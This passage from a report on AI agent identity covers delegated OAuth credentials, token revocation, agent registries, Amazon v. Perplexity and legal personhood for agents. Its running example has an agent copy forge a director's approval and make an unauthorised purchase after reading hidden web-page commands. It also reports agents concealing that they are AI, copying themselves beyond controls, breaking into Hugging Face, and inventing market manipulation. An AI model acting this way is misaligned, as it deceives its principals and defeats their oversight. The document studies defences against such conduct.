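The best reason to decentralize is to avoid depending on a single issuer, which could fail or shut people out. DigiNotar's collapse left its customers without usable certificates. A firm with its own DID that lost one issuer's credential could get another issuer to vouch for it and keep the same identifier. A hobbyist whom no issuer wants to serve could at least build a record under one key. Decentralization is especially attractive for agents that deal with companies in many countries, which are unlikely to agree on one registrar.

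Decentralization doesn't remove the need for trusted issuers, though. A dealer can learn almost nothing from a DID that its owner just created, so the dealer still has to decide whose credentials to believe. Most dealers will probably use a large company's list of approved issuers, much as people rely on the certificate authorities that come with their browser. Even so, a firm dropped from one list can keep its DID and deal with anyone who uses another list.

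A more serious objection is that control of a key does not show who is responsible. Sporny and colleagues allow a DID's controller to be autonomous software, and they warn that a DID may come to refer to something else, as when a sole trader forms a limited company and keeps the old identifier. Suppliers may not care as long as someone pays the bills, but after a fraud it matters a great deal whether the trader or the company owes the money. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* acknowledges that its records can't make a pseudonymous owner pay.

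*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its operator, software version, permitted tasks and authority over a wallet. A company credential could supply the operator's name, and a dealer can require one before shipping €48,000 of laptops. This requirement would exclude some honest agents, but only from sales where the dealer has a lot to lose.

For very small sales, it may not be worth asking for a name. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on Base for which they could trace payments had received $0.70. That is too little to sue over, and a seller can ask for payment in advance.

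Deposits can protect victims, who can recover money without knowing who put it up. But the deposit has to be large enough to cover all the copies together. If 18 copies share a €50,000 deposit and each places a €48,000 order on credit, dealers are owed €864,000 and could lose €814,000 even after taking the whole deposit.

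## Delegated credentials in existing login standards

Many laptop dealers already let other companies' software into their ordering systems, but few have ever looked up a DID. Most of the standards bodies working on agents want to extend the login systems these dealers already use, so that an agent's token also records who authorised the agent.

### OAuth, token exchange and workload identity

To let a scheduling app read their Google calendar, a user logs in to Google and approves the request. Google then sends the app an *access token*, a credential that lets it read the calendar but not the email, so the user doesn't have to give the app a password. This process uses OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, and the service that issues the tokens is called an *authorisation server*. OpenID Connect, a standard based on OAuth, also lets the app find out who logged in.

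Many agents already use OAuth. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting models to outside tools, relies on it to control what an agent may do, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), finds that OAuth works well for agents within a single *trust domain*, such as one company's network, where everyone accepts the same authorisation server.

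OAuth's designers planned for one person using one app. *Token exchange*, an OAuth extension that became a standard in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another, usually with less authority. The new token can name both the party whose authority it carries and the party using it. If it names only the first, the agent is impersonating the user, and when the agent buys something, the shop's records will show that the user placed the order. If it names both, the agent is acting by delegation.

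South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, say a shop should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. They propose adding two tokens to the user's ordinary login token, one describing the agent and one recording the delegation.

A limit on an agent belongs in its token rather than its prompt. If a traveller pastes card details into an agent's instructions and asks it to stay within a budget, only the model's good behaviour protects the money. If a booking site stores the card and enforces the spending limit, it can refuse a flight that exceeds it, whatever the model does.

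Before issuing a token for copy 11, the server needs evidence that copy 11 is the one that will use it. A password stored inside the agent would be poor evidence, because anyone who copies the agent copies the password too. *Workload identity* systems avoid stored passwords. In SPIFFE, an open specification for data centres, software on the host machine inspects the process requesting a credential, including which program it runs and under which account, then gives it a short-lived credential with a name such as `spiffe://softwarefirm.example/purchasing`. WIMSE, a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, is working on identity for workloads that call one another across several systems.

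All 17 copies could easily get the same name because they run the same program. To get a name that ends in `copy-11`, the operator has to register each copy separately. OAuth has a similar problem, because people have not always been clear about whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this problem at IETF 127 in November.

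### Seventeen tokens for seventeen copies

Suppose the furniture maker buys through an online marketplace, and every dealer there accepts tokens from the marketplace's authorisation server. Just before nine, the purchasing manager logs in and allows the software firm's agent to place orders of up to €50,000 each until 31 December. The server records this *grant*. At nine it gives the coordinator a one-hour access token and a *refresh token*. The refresh token works only at the server, where the coordinator uses it to get a new access token every hour.

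At ten the coordinator starts its copies and sends the server 17 exchange requests. The request for copy 11 contains the coordinator's own token, copy 11's workload credential and the permission that copy 11 needs. The server checks that the coordinator isn't asking for more than it has, then signs a token that lasts ten minutes. The coordinator repeats the request every ten minutes while copy 11 is working. At 10:40 copy 11 receives this token:

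| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The marketplace's server | Shows whose public key to use |
| `sub` (subject) | The furniture maker | Shows whose authority this is |
| `client_id` | The software firm's purchasing agent | Identifies the software |
| `act` (actor) | Copy 11, and inside that entry, the coordinator | Records who is acting and who delegated to it |
| `aud` (audience) | Office-equipment dealers on the marketplace | Stops anyone using the token elsewhere |
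| `scope` | Order office equipment, up to €50,000 an order | Sets the limits |
| `iat`, `exp` | 10:40, 10:50 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | A hash of copy 11's public key | Ties the token to a key |
| `jti` (token number) | 8841 | Lets people find the token in a log |

Copy 11 sends the laptop dealer the €48,000 order with this token. The dealer's software already has the marketplace's public key and uses it to check the token's signature. It then checks that the token is meant for office-equipment dealers, has not expired and covers an order of this kind and size. Copy 11 also has to sign the request with the secret key that matches the hash. All the checks pass, so the dealer ships the laptops.

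The coordinator narrowed copy 11's permission to its share of the shopping list but did not lower the spending limit. No copy can place a larger order than the coordinator could, but if all 17 copies place one order at the limit, they will spend €850,000. A token can't keep a running total, and each dealer sees only its own orders. If the furniture maker wants to cap the total, the marketplace has to add up the copies' orders.

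*Rich Authorization Requests*, another OAuth extension, allows a token to contain detailed conditions, such as a maximum of €5,000 an order or delivery only to the furniture maker's own workshops. Either condition would have blocked copy 11's order for the laptops. The approval that copy 11 forged in the finance director's name should make no difference, because the server never signed it. If the furniture maker wants the director to approve large orders, the server can request that approval directly from the director before issuing a token.

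An investigator can start with the token number in the dealer's log, 8841. The marketplace's log shows that the server issued this token in exchange for the coordinator's token, which came from the grant the purchasing manager approved. The software firm can then look up the machine that ran copy 11 and, if the firm kept the records, what copy 11 had read.

The dealer can see most of this chain in the token, but the coordinator doesn't sign its own step, so the dealer has to trust that the marketplace's server recorded the chain correctly. Under the token exchange standard, dealers should base their decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as background information. A dealer who distrusts the coordinator is therefore not supposed to refuse copy 11 for that reason alone.

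### Revoking copy 11, the coordinator and the grant

At 10:45 somebody at the furniture maker notices the laptops. How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how each dealer checks tokens. A dealer that checks online asks the server every time whether the token is still active. A dealer that checks offline looks only at the token's signature and contents, so it will accept a revoked token until the token expires.

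The table assumes that when the server cancels a token, it also cancels every token that came from it.

| Revoked at 10:45 | Dealers who check online | Dealers who check offline | What can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 11's token | Refuse copy 11 immediately and accept the rest | Accept copy 11 until 10:50 | The coordinator can request another token for copy 11 |
| The coordinator's access and refresh tokens | Refuse all 18 instances immediately | Accept the copies until 10:50 and the coordinator until 11:00 | The software firm can start a new coordinator under the same grant |
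| The furniture maker's grant | Refuse all 18 instances immediately | Accept the copies until 10:50 and the coordinator until 11:00 | Nothing, until the purchasing manager approves a new grant |

To stop copy 11 permanently, the server has to block its name as well as its token, but the coordinator could still start a replacement. Someone revoking the coordinator's access token can also easily forget to revoke its refresh token, which the coordinator can use to get a new access token.

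Not every server revokes tokens the way the table assumes. OAuth's 2013 revocation standard advises a server that revokes a refresh token to also revoke the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. But the token exchange standard lets each server decide whether revoking a token also revokes the tokens issued in exchange for it. If the marketplace's server doesn't revoke those too, then after the coordinator's tokens are revoked at 10:45, all 17 copies' tokens will keep working until 10:50, even at dealers who check online.

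The problem is worse if copies can exchange tokens themselves. At 10:44 copy 11 could trade its token for one that lasts until 10:54 and give that to a helper. At 10:53 the helper could trade it for one that lasts until 11:03, and these trades could continue long after the furniture maker had revoked copy 11's token. A server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it came from, so copy 11's helpers would lose their authority by 10:50.

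Checking offline is faster and works when the server is down, so dealers have good reasons to do it, as browser makers did with web certificates. A sensible compromise is to check small orders offline and check orders over, say, €1,000 with the server.

### Stolen tokens and what hardware can prove

Many agents today carry tokens or keys that work for anyone who has them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (DPoP), a standard that ties a token to a key pair, as copy 11's token is. For each request, copy 11 signs a short statement containing the web address and the time. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce that signature.

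DPoP does not help if the thief also has the secret key, or if the operator starts several copies from a snapshot that contains it. To guard against this, the operator can keep the key in a security chip that signs messages but never releases the key. A clone of copy 11 on another machine then can't use copy 11's token. But an intruder who is still on the original machine may be able to get signatures from the chip, and so may other copies on that machine unless each has its own protected key. Hardware keys also make legitimate moves harder, because a provider that shifts copy 11 to a different server partway through a task has to register a new key.

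The same kind of chip can provide evidence of what software a machine is running, through *remote attestation*. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each program it loads. The chip signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the authorisation server, which checks the hashes against an approved list before it issues a token. If the operator also hashes the model's weights and instructions, the server can detect a substitute model far more reliably than by timing its replies. Commercial products are starting to combine such features. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform with software controls on running agents and optional hardware monitoring.

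Attestation can't show that an agent will behave well. All 17 copies of the purchasing agent would produce the same hashes, even though only one of them ordered a laptop. If copy 11 read a web page with hidden commands at 10:35, its weights, original instructions and key would still match the approved ones at 10:40.

### One template for many agents

Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID in 2025 to manage agents in the same system as a company's staff accounts. It groups agent identities under a template called a *blueprint*. The software firm could set up one blueprint for the purchasing agent and a separate identity for each copy. Each identity has its own log entries and permissions, so an administrator can disable copy 11 without affecting the others.

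The login credentials belong to the blueprint, and the operator's software uses them to get tokens for any identity under it. Disabling the blueprint therefore stops new tokens for every copy, including ones the administrator doesn't know about. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials can act as any of the copies. Tokens already in use can keep working until they expire, typically after about an hour, unless the service they give access to checks for changes sooner.

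### Finished standards and drafts

Much of the purchasing example uses finished standards, but a good deal of the work specific to agents is still in draft. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft on the IETF's website doesn't necessarily have the organisation's support.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finished standards | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, token revocation, token exchange, DPoP, Rich Authorization Requests |
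| Published industry specification | SPIFFE |
| In progress in IETF groups during 2026 | OAuth 2.1, WIMSE's documents, Transaction Tokens |
| Individual proposals | AGTP Identifier Chain, OpenID Connect for Agents |

*Transaction Tokens* would carry details of the original request through a series of services and help ensure that authority shrinks at each step. IETF 127 also included an exploratory session, AUDIT, on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Such sessions help the IETF decide whether to start a working group, so a standard from this one would be years away.

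The individual proposals go further. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) would add delegation chains and attestation to OpenID Connect. It is one author's design, despite the "1.0" in its title and the description of it as a standard extension in its subtitle.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every record of an agent's action include a hash of the previous record, so that an auditor can detect removed or altered records. An agent's permanent identifier is the hash of a signed document that names its owner. The identifier changes when the owner does, so a fraudster couldn't buy an agent's good record as they could with an ERC-8004 token. But if all 17 copies kept the coordinator's identifier, 17 different records could follow the same earlier one and split the chain, so each copy would need its own identifier. The June version of the draft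 was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

NIST has so far concentrated on applying existing standards. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on basic questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for only one task and how to handle revocation. They received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In an August post that drew on these responses, NIST concluded that most of the problems were decades old, including shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad access. It recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

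In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in October. The project is meant to end with a practical guide that includes example systems built in NIST's own laboratory. A small software firm could find that more useful than another draft.

### When the chain leaves the marketplace

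The purchasing example depends on every dealer trusting one server. A timber yard outside the marketplace may have its own authorisation server, which has no record of copy 11. The yard can agree to accept the marketplace's tokens and exchange them for its own. An IETF draft called the *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* would standardise a similar exchange between companies.

Revocation then becomes much slower. Suppose the yard's server accepts copy 11's ten-minute token at 10:44 and issues one of its own that lasts an hour. If the furniture maker cancels its grant at 10:45, copy 11 can still buy timber until 11:44. An OpenID Foundation standard lets one company's server notify another of such changes, but the two companies have to set up the connection beforehand.

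Longer chains are even harder to verify because they run through servers that each service doesn't control. For example, copy 11 might hire another company's price-comparison agent, which then hires a third company's agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no standard ready for everyday use that would let every service in such a chain verify the path back to the person who started it. South also warns that agents can create subagents without any clear mechanism to reduce their authority at each step. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that incident responders can't revoke authority if they can't locate it.

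NIST's project won't solve this problem soon. Booth and colleagues limit its first phase to agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Copy 11 falls into the excluded group when it emails a laptop dealer who doesn't know the buyer.

### Borrowed logins and too many approvals

An agent can bypass delegated credentials by using its owner's password. South notes that agents that operate a web browser, clicking buttons as a person would, avoid the controls that depend on OAuth tokens. To a shop, such an agent looks like an ordinary customer. To cut the agent off, the owner has to change the password and end every open session, including their own.

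Borrowed logins can cause harm even when nobody is dishonest. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as a doctor who is viewing everything, including a specialist's video. The agent makes its recommendation without the video, and the doctor overlooks a standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. A token describing the agent's limits could have led the portal to request a human review.

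NIST acknowledged in an August post that consumer services have the hardest time with this, because they don't control their customers' agents and may not be able to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passwordless login, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that tie agents to their users. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

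An agent with its own valid token may still do something its principal never wanted. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that an agent's identity shows who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Copy 11's order is an example, since every field in its token was correct. Narrower permissions reduce the risk, but somebody has to set them before knowing exactly what the agent will need. If they are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more.

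Asking a person to approve every token becomes impractical as the number of copies grows. If the purchasing manager had to approve every ten-minute token for 17 copies, there would be 102 requests an hour, or one about every 35 seconds. NIST compares such frequent requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An approval given that way is also weak evidence that the manager authorised an order. Asking only about unusual orders makes more sense.

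### What the records reveal about the user

Records that help an investigator can also expose private information about the person using an agent. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of the agent's instructions and limits could reveal all of this, far more than a list of airline websites would.

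No single shop needs that much information. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent has permission without learning who gave it. As with personhood credentials, the marketplace could give each dealer a different pseudonym for the furniture maker, which OpenID Connect already allows, and reveal the real name only to an investigator with a court order. But the marketplace would still know about every purchase, and every online check would show it which dealer was dealing with which copy, the same privacy problem OCSP had.

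Hood's proposal, by contrast, would have an agent send its owner's identifier with every request, and the recipient could use it to look up the owner's legal identity. That would have given the laptop dealer someone to sue, but it would also have revealed the owner's name to every shop that copy 11 asked for a price.

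## Instance identifiers and registries of responsible persons

A passer-by learns almost nothing from a car's licence plate, but the police can use it to find the owner. Several proposals would give AI agents a similar number that anyone dealing with them could write down, with a separate record linking it to a person or company. The proposals differ in what gets a number, who keeps the record and what happens when an agent copies itself.

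### A number for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance instead of each model. It compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single Boeing 747 with its own maintenance history. Instances of one model can behave very differently, because users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. A warning about one instance's ID would affect only that instance, not everyone who uses the same model.

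The ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier has the form `system:instance`, where the first half is the same for all instances of a system and the second is unique to each instance. Attributes can be any information that helps someone decide whether to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system and its test results, a list of past incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. More sensitive attributes, such as the user's name, could be visible only to the authorities.

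The company that runs the system for its users would issue the ID and attach it to every request the instance sends to an outside service. In the laptop case, that company would be the software firm.

The laptop dealer would need protection against three kinds of cheating. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the dealer, invent one and attribute it to the software firm, or attach copy 11's real ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption deals with alteration, and a signature from the software firm deals with invention. The misuse of a real ID is harder to prevent, because the firm has to tie the ID to each message copy 11 sends. The dealer also has to trust the firm to keep the attributes accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it.

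They also give rules for what to do when instances split or combine:

| Event | Identifier |
|---|---|
| A user starts a new session | A new one |
| The operator reloads a saved session | The old one, because past incidents still matter |
| One session splits into two branches | A new one for each branch, linked to the original |
| Several instances combine into one system | A new one, linked to all the parts |
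| Someone trains the model further | A new system identifier, linked to the old one |

Under these rules, each of the 17 copies would get its own identifier, linked to the coordinator's. The rules are less clear about reruns. If the software firm restores copy 11's saved state five times to find out what went wrong, the five instances could count as reloads, which keep copy 11's identifier, or as branches, which don't.

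An operator can also miss a copy. A user could paste copy 11's transcript into a new session, and the new instance would seem unrelated. A user could also write a program that combines answers from two companies' models, and neither company would know that the combined system existed. Companies could look for such cases by comparing what their users type, but Chan and colleagues would reserve such invasive monitoring for high-stakes uses.

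The links between instances are most useful to an investigator. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates subagents at several AI companies and has each make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each subagent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police get a warrant for the AI companies' logs and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably find the same person by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

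### Who would ask for an ID?

Users gain little from having their agents show IDs, so the demand has to come from others. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer. Online services could limit what agents without IDs can do, and large companies could refuse to deal with them. Website encryption became normal in much the same way, without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers displayed warnings about unencrypted sites. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials for now, in areas such as payments and phone calls, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

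*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates identity binding from certification, and either can exist without the other. *Identity binding* means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent or its actions. *Certification* means vouching for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent's ID can hold the results of both. Copy 11 could have a certificate for passing a security test even if nobody knew who owned it, and the dealer could know who owned an agent that nobody had tested.

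Identity binding doesn't determine who is liable. According to the 2025 paper, the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both could all bear some responsibility.

Certification can even make things worse. The paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. A 2009 study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Dishonest operators have more to gain from a seal than honest ones do, so a careless certifier will tend to attract them.

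### A registry with a different name for each dealer

In August 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, held a workshop on rules and systems for AI agents. The 25 participants came from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the ID system they designed.

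An agent registers with a third party, which records the person or company responsible for it. The agent then uses a *pairwise pseudonym*, a different identifier for each party it deals with. The registry also holds an *agent profile*, which lists the agent's models and the tests they have been through, the company that provides the agent, its principal, its permissions and who approved them.

Suppose the software firm registers copy 11 with the furniture maker as its principal. The laptop dealer knows copy 11 as L-4471 and a timber yard knows it as T-9020, so they can't match their records of it. The dealer can choose how much to check. It might ignore the number when selling a €30 keyboard, or just ask the registry whether L-4471 exists. For a €48,000 order, it asks what L-4471 may buy, and the registry replies that the principal has approved orders of up to €50,000. The dealer ships the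 laptops, because the profile contains nothing about delivery addresses.

A week later the furniture maker refuses to pay. The dealer has only the number L-4471, but a neutral third party holds the link between that number and its principal, and must disclose it if the proper legal process requires it. The dealer takes its evidence to a court and gets the furniture maker's name. The profile also names the software firm, whose logs may show what copy 11 had read before it placed the order. With only an email, the dealer might never have found out whom to sue.

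The pseudonyms also make it harder to warn others. If the laptop dealer bans L-4471, the timber yard won't recognise that number and will go on dealing with T-9020. Only the registry can tell that both numbers belong to the same agent, so it would have to pass on complaints, and the design doesn't specify when it should. Cancelling copy 11's registration would affect only its dealings with those who check the registry, because the design makes checking optional.

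### Forks, clones and merges

Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system must handle agents that split into different versions, make identical copies of themselves or merge with other agents. They say it should also record an agent's ancestry and permissions over time, and work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain how a system would do this.

Whether each copy needs its own registration is an open question, with the same trade-off as sharing a DID. Suppose the purchasing agent deals with 40 suppliers. Its 18 copies need 40 pseudonyms if they share one registration, and 720 if each registers separately and deals with every supplier. With separate registrations, copies 3, 4 and 5 could again pose as three rival bidders unless the registry shows the dealer that they have the same principal.

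Another question is whether a new version should inherit the complaints against its ancestor. If every copy does, a brief period of misconduct by one instance could ruin the reputation of thousands of harmless ones, but if none does, an operator can get a clean record by making a copy.

Merging is harder still. If the furniture maker's agent merges with a paint company's agent that is allowed to buy solvents, the merged agent could have both agents' permissions or only those they shared. A cautious registry would allow only the shared permissions until both companies approved more, and would hold both companies responsible in the meantime.

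An agent that runs for only 20 milliseconds can't register in the ordinary way. A message from Europe to a registry in California and back takes more than 100 milliseconds, so the agent would be gone before the reply arrived. Its parent would have to register it in advance or have the authority to issue its ID.

### AULA and the registration of every copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more detailed rules for copying. Its system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would register each agent and tie it to an identified person or company. The paper calls any agent created by another agent a *replicant*, whether it is a copy or a helper with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a *collection*, and all of them get their authority from the same responsible person.

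Before the work starts, that person sets rules for whether the agent may copy itself, how many replicants it may create, whether those may create others, and which models and machines they may run on. The rules also limit what each replicant can spend and how long its credential lasts. When the coordinator tries to start copy 11, a program called the *legal interlock* checks the request against these rules. If the request passes, copy 11 gets an entry under the coordinator's in the registry before it does anything else. The rules also require the operator to retire copy 11 when it finishes its work.

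Treating the agents as one collection solves some problems that individual limits can't. The furniture maker could cap the collection's total orders at, say, €100,000, instead of relying on a marketplace to add up the copies' orders. A similar cap applies to requests for human approval. If the copies send more requests than the responsible person can review, the interlock reduces what they may do or stops them from making more copies. An agent also can't approve a request from a replicant it created.

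A traditional legal rule has a similar purpose. A human agent normally can't delegate authority without the principal's permission, because the principal chose that agent for their judgement. The rule doesn't cover AI agents, which aren't agents in the legal sense, but Blycha and colleagues think the reason behind it may apply even more strongly to software that can create helpers faster than anyone can review them.

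AULA's rules can also make the responsible person liable for unregistered replicants that an agent creates. Otherwise, an operator could avoid liability by not registering a copy. But a private agreement binds only those who accept it, so binding everyone else would require legislation.

As in other delegation chains, revoking the coordinator's credential should cut off every copy, as long as the dealers check. The bigger weakness is that the interlock must detect the copying. If copy 11 copies itself onto a hacked machine, the new copy has no entry and no interlock. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own hardware, and they list testing the system among the remaining work.

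### Do agents identify themselves?

Researchers largely agree that such credentials are valuable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes attribution as the part of agent infrastructure where approaches have converged most. Products on sale at the end of 2025 were far behind the research.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published a stable name and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six sent names like the Chrome browser's, so their traffic looked like a person's. One product, Browser Use, advertised that its agent browses "like a human".

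These figures come from public documents and letters to the companies, not from tests, so some of the 21 may disclose more than they document. The data stop at 31 December 2025 and omit several major agents that have appeared since.

Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. Websites can check these signatures with a public key that OpenAI publishes. *Web Bot Auth*, a standard that an IETF working group is developing, builds on the same method and gives websites a common way to find the right public key.

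A signature of this kind identifies the product, not the instance or the user. A shop that has trouble with one customer's agent can tell that the agent came from OpenAI, but blocking the key would also block everyone else's ChatGPT Agent. The shop would need something like an instance identifier to block only that customer's agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents that identify themselves are also easier to turn away. Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and later sued. In March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts.

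The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order on 4 August. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, since the federal hacking law applies to someone who does so without permission (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the user's own machine. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, while the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

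Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

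The August ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims, and it may not cover agents that work differently. ChatGPT Agent runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts, and the furniture maker's 18 instances run in data centres that the software firm pays for. In both cases the company's own machines contact the shop, so a court could decide that the company accesses the site.

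Contract law may also make the user responsible. When Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, on 20 September, it told shoppers that letting in an unauthorised agent broke conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing but could still block it, so shops can evidently detect some agents that don't identify themselves.

Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and Meta refused. A company in Meta's position has little reason to label its agent if shops will use the label to block the agent. Labels will probably spread only where sites offer something in return, such as faster service or fewer CAPTCHAs, or where a law or contract requires them.

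### Criminals, open-weight models and privacy

Criminals won't register their agents if they can avoid it. Supporters of registries reply that a bank or telephone company can refuse an unregistered agent, which then has trouble getting money or reaching victims. This works for things that the agent needs and can't steal, but not against an agent that breaks in, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, or one that passes for a person. A criminal can also register through a front company or borrow someone else's registered agent. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a teenager.

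But many operators whose agents cause harm aren't criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't plan to attack Hugging Face or mislead the Philadelphia police, and both would presumably have registered their agents. Knowing the operator also makes legal action possible. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

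Open-weight models are a harder problem, because someone who runs one at home has no AI company to issue an ID. The 2024 paper suggests issuing IDs through a free automatic service like Let's Encrypt, so that hobbyists don't have to rent an agent from a large company to use a website. Such a service could confirm who the hobbyist is, but the hobbyist controls the software that reports new copies and could turn the reporting off.

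Some agents may eventually have no operator to register them. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 on whether models can replicate themselves without access to a data centre. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking agents for more information before they can rent AI chips. This could slow a large swarm, but not an agent that fits on a stolen laptop.

Registries could also become tools of surveillance. If suppliers consult a registry on every order, its operator can see who a furniture maker buys from and when, just as a marketplace's operator can. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that hackers or governments could get hold of the records linking IDs to users, and that services could use IDs to rank people and unfairly refuse some of them. Such misuse is harder if the furniture maker has a different pseudonym for each supplier and a separate body holds the real names,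 because a leak from either the registry or that body would reveal less. But a government that can compel both would still get everything. Two suppliers that deliver to the same workshop can also match their customer by its address, despite the different pseudonyms.

Requiring IDs from agents could also affect people who have never used one. A website that demands IDs only from agents has to know which visitors are agents. The 2024 paper suggested asking for an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA, but programs can now pass CAPTCHAs. The site might instead ask everyone without an agent ID to prove that they are human, which would shut out people who can't get a personhood credential. Hadfield and colleagues recognise this problem and want to keep such checks to a minimum.

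One way to avoid it is to make the check depend on the action instead of the visitor. Anyone who opens a bank account already has to show identification, whether a person or a program fills in the form. Another is the 2025 paper's idea of *agent channels*, separate entrances to a service with simpler pages or higher limits for agents. Operators would choose them because they work better, and nobody else would have to prove anything. Chan and colleagues thought this might be urgent, because agents were still bad at using ordinary web pages and would soon improve. Comet and Muse can already shop on Amazon's ordinary pages, so a separate entrance would now have to offer their users something more.

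## The algorithmic corporation: a legal entity for a changing group of agents

A registry can give the laptop dealer a person or company to sue. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs a way to penalise the agents themselves, because suing the humans behind them won't prevent enough harm. They propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. The company would have its own money, and a court could take some of it if the agents caused harm. Argentina's government and a Delaware committee drafted bills for AI-run companies in 2026.

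### Why suing the owner may not be enough

Sometimes a victim can't recover anything from an agent's owner, who may be dead, abroad or out of money. Arbel and colleagues are more concerned about owners who can pay but couldn't have prevented the harm. They imagine that a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can punish only Walmart. Walmart could perhaps have screened its staff better, and courts sometimes hold employers liable for failing to do so. But the employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it.

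Arbel and colleagues see an AI agent's owner as being in much the same position as Walmart. An agent's goals come from its training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it comes across while working, so no human knows exactly what they are. They compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach it only to use the bedroom instead. They also cite a study in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed, without being asked, pump-and-dump schemes that drive up a share's price before selling. They argue that making the owner pay deters nobody when no practical precaution would have prevented the harm.

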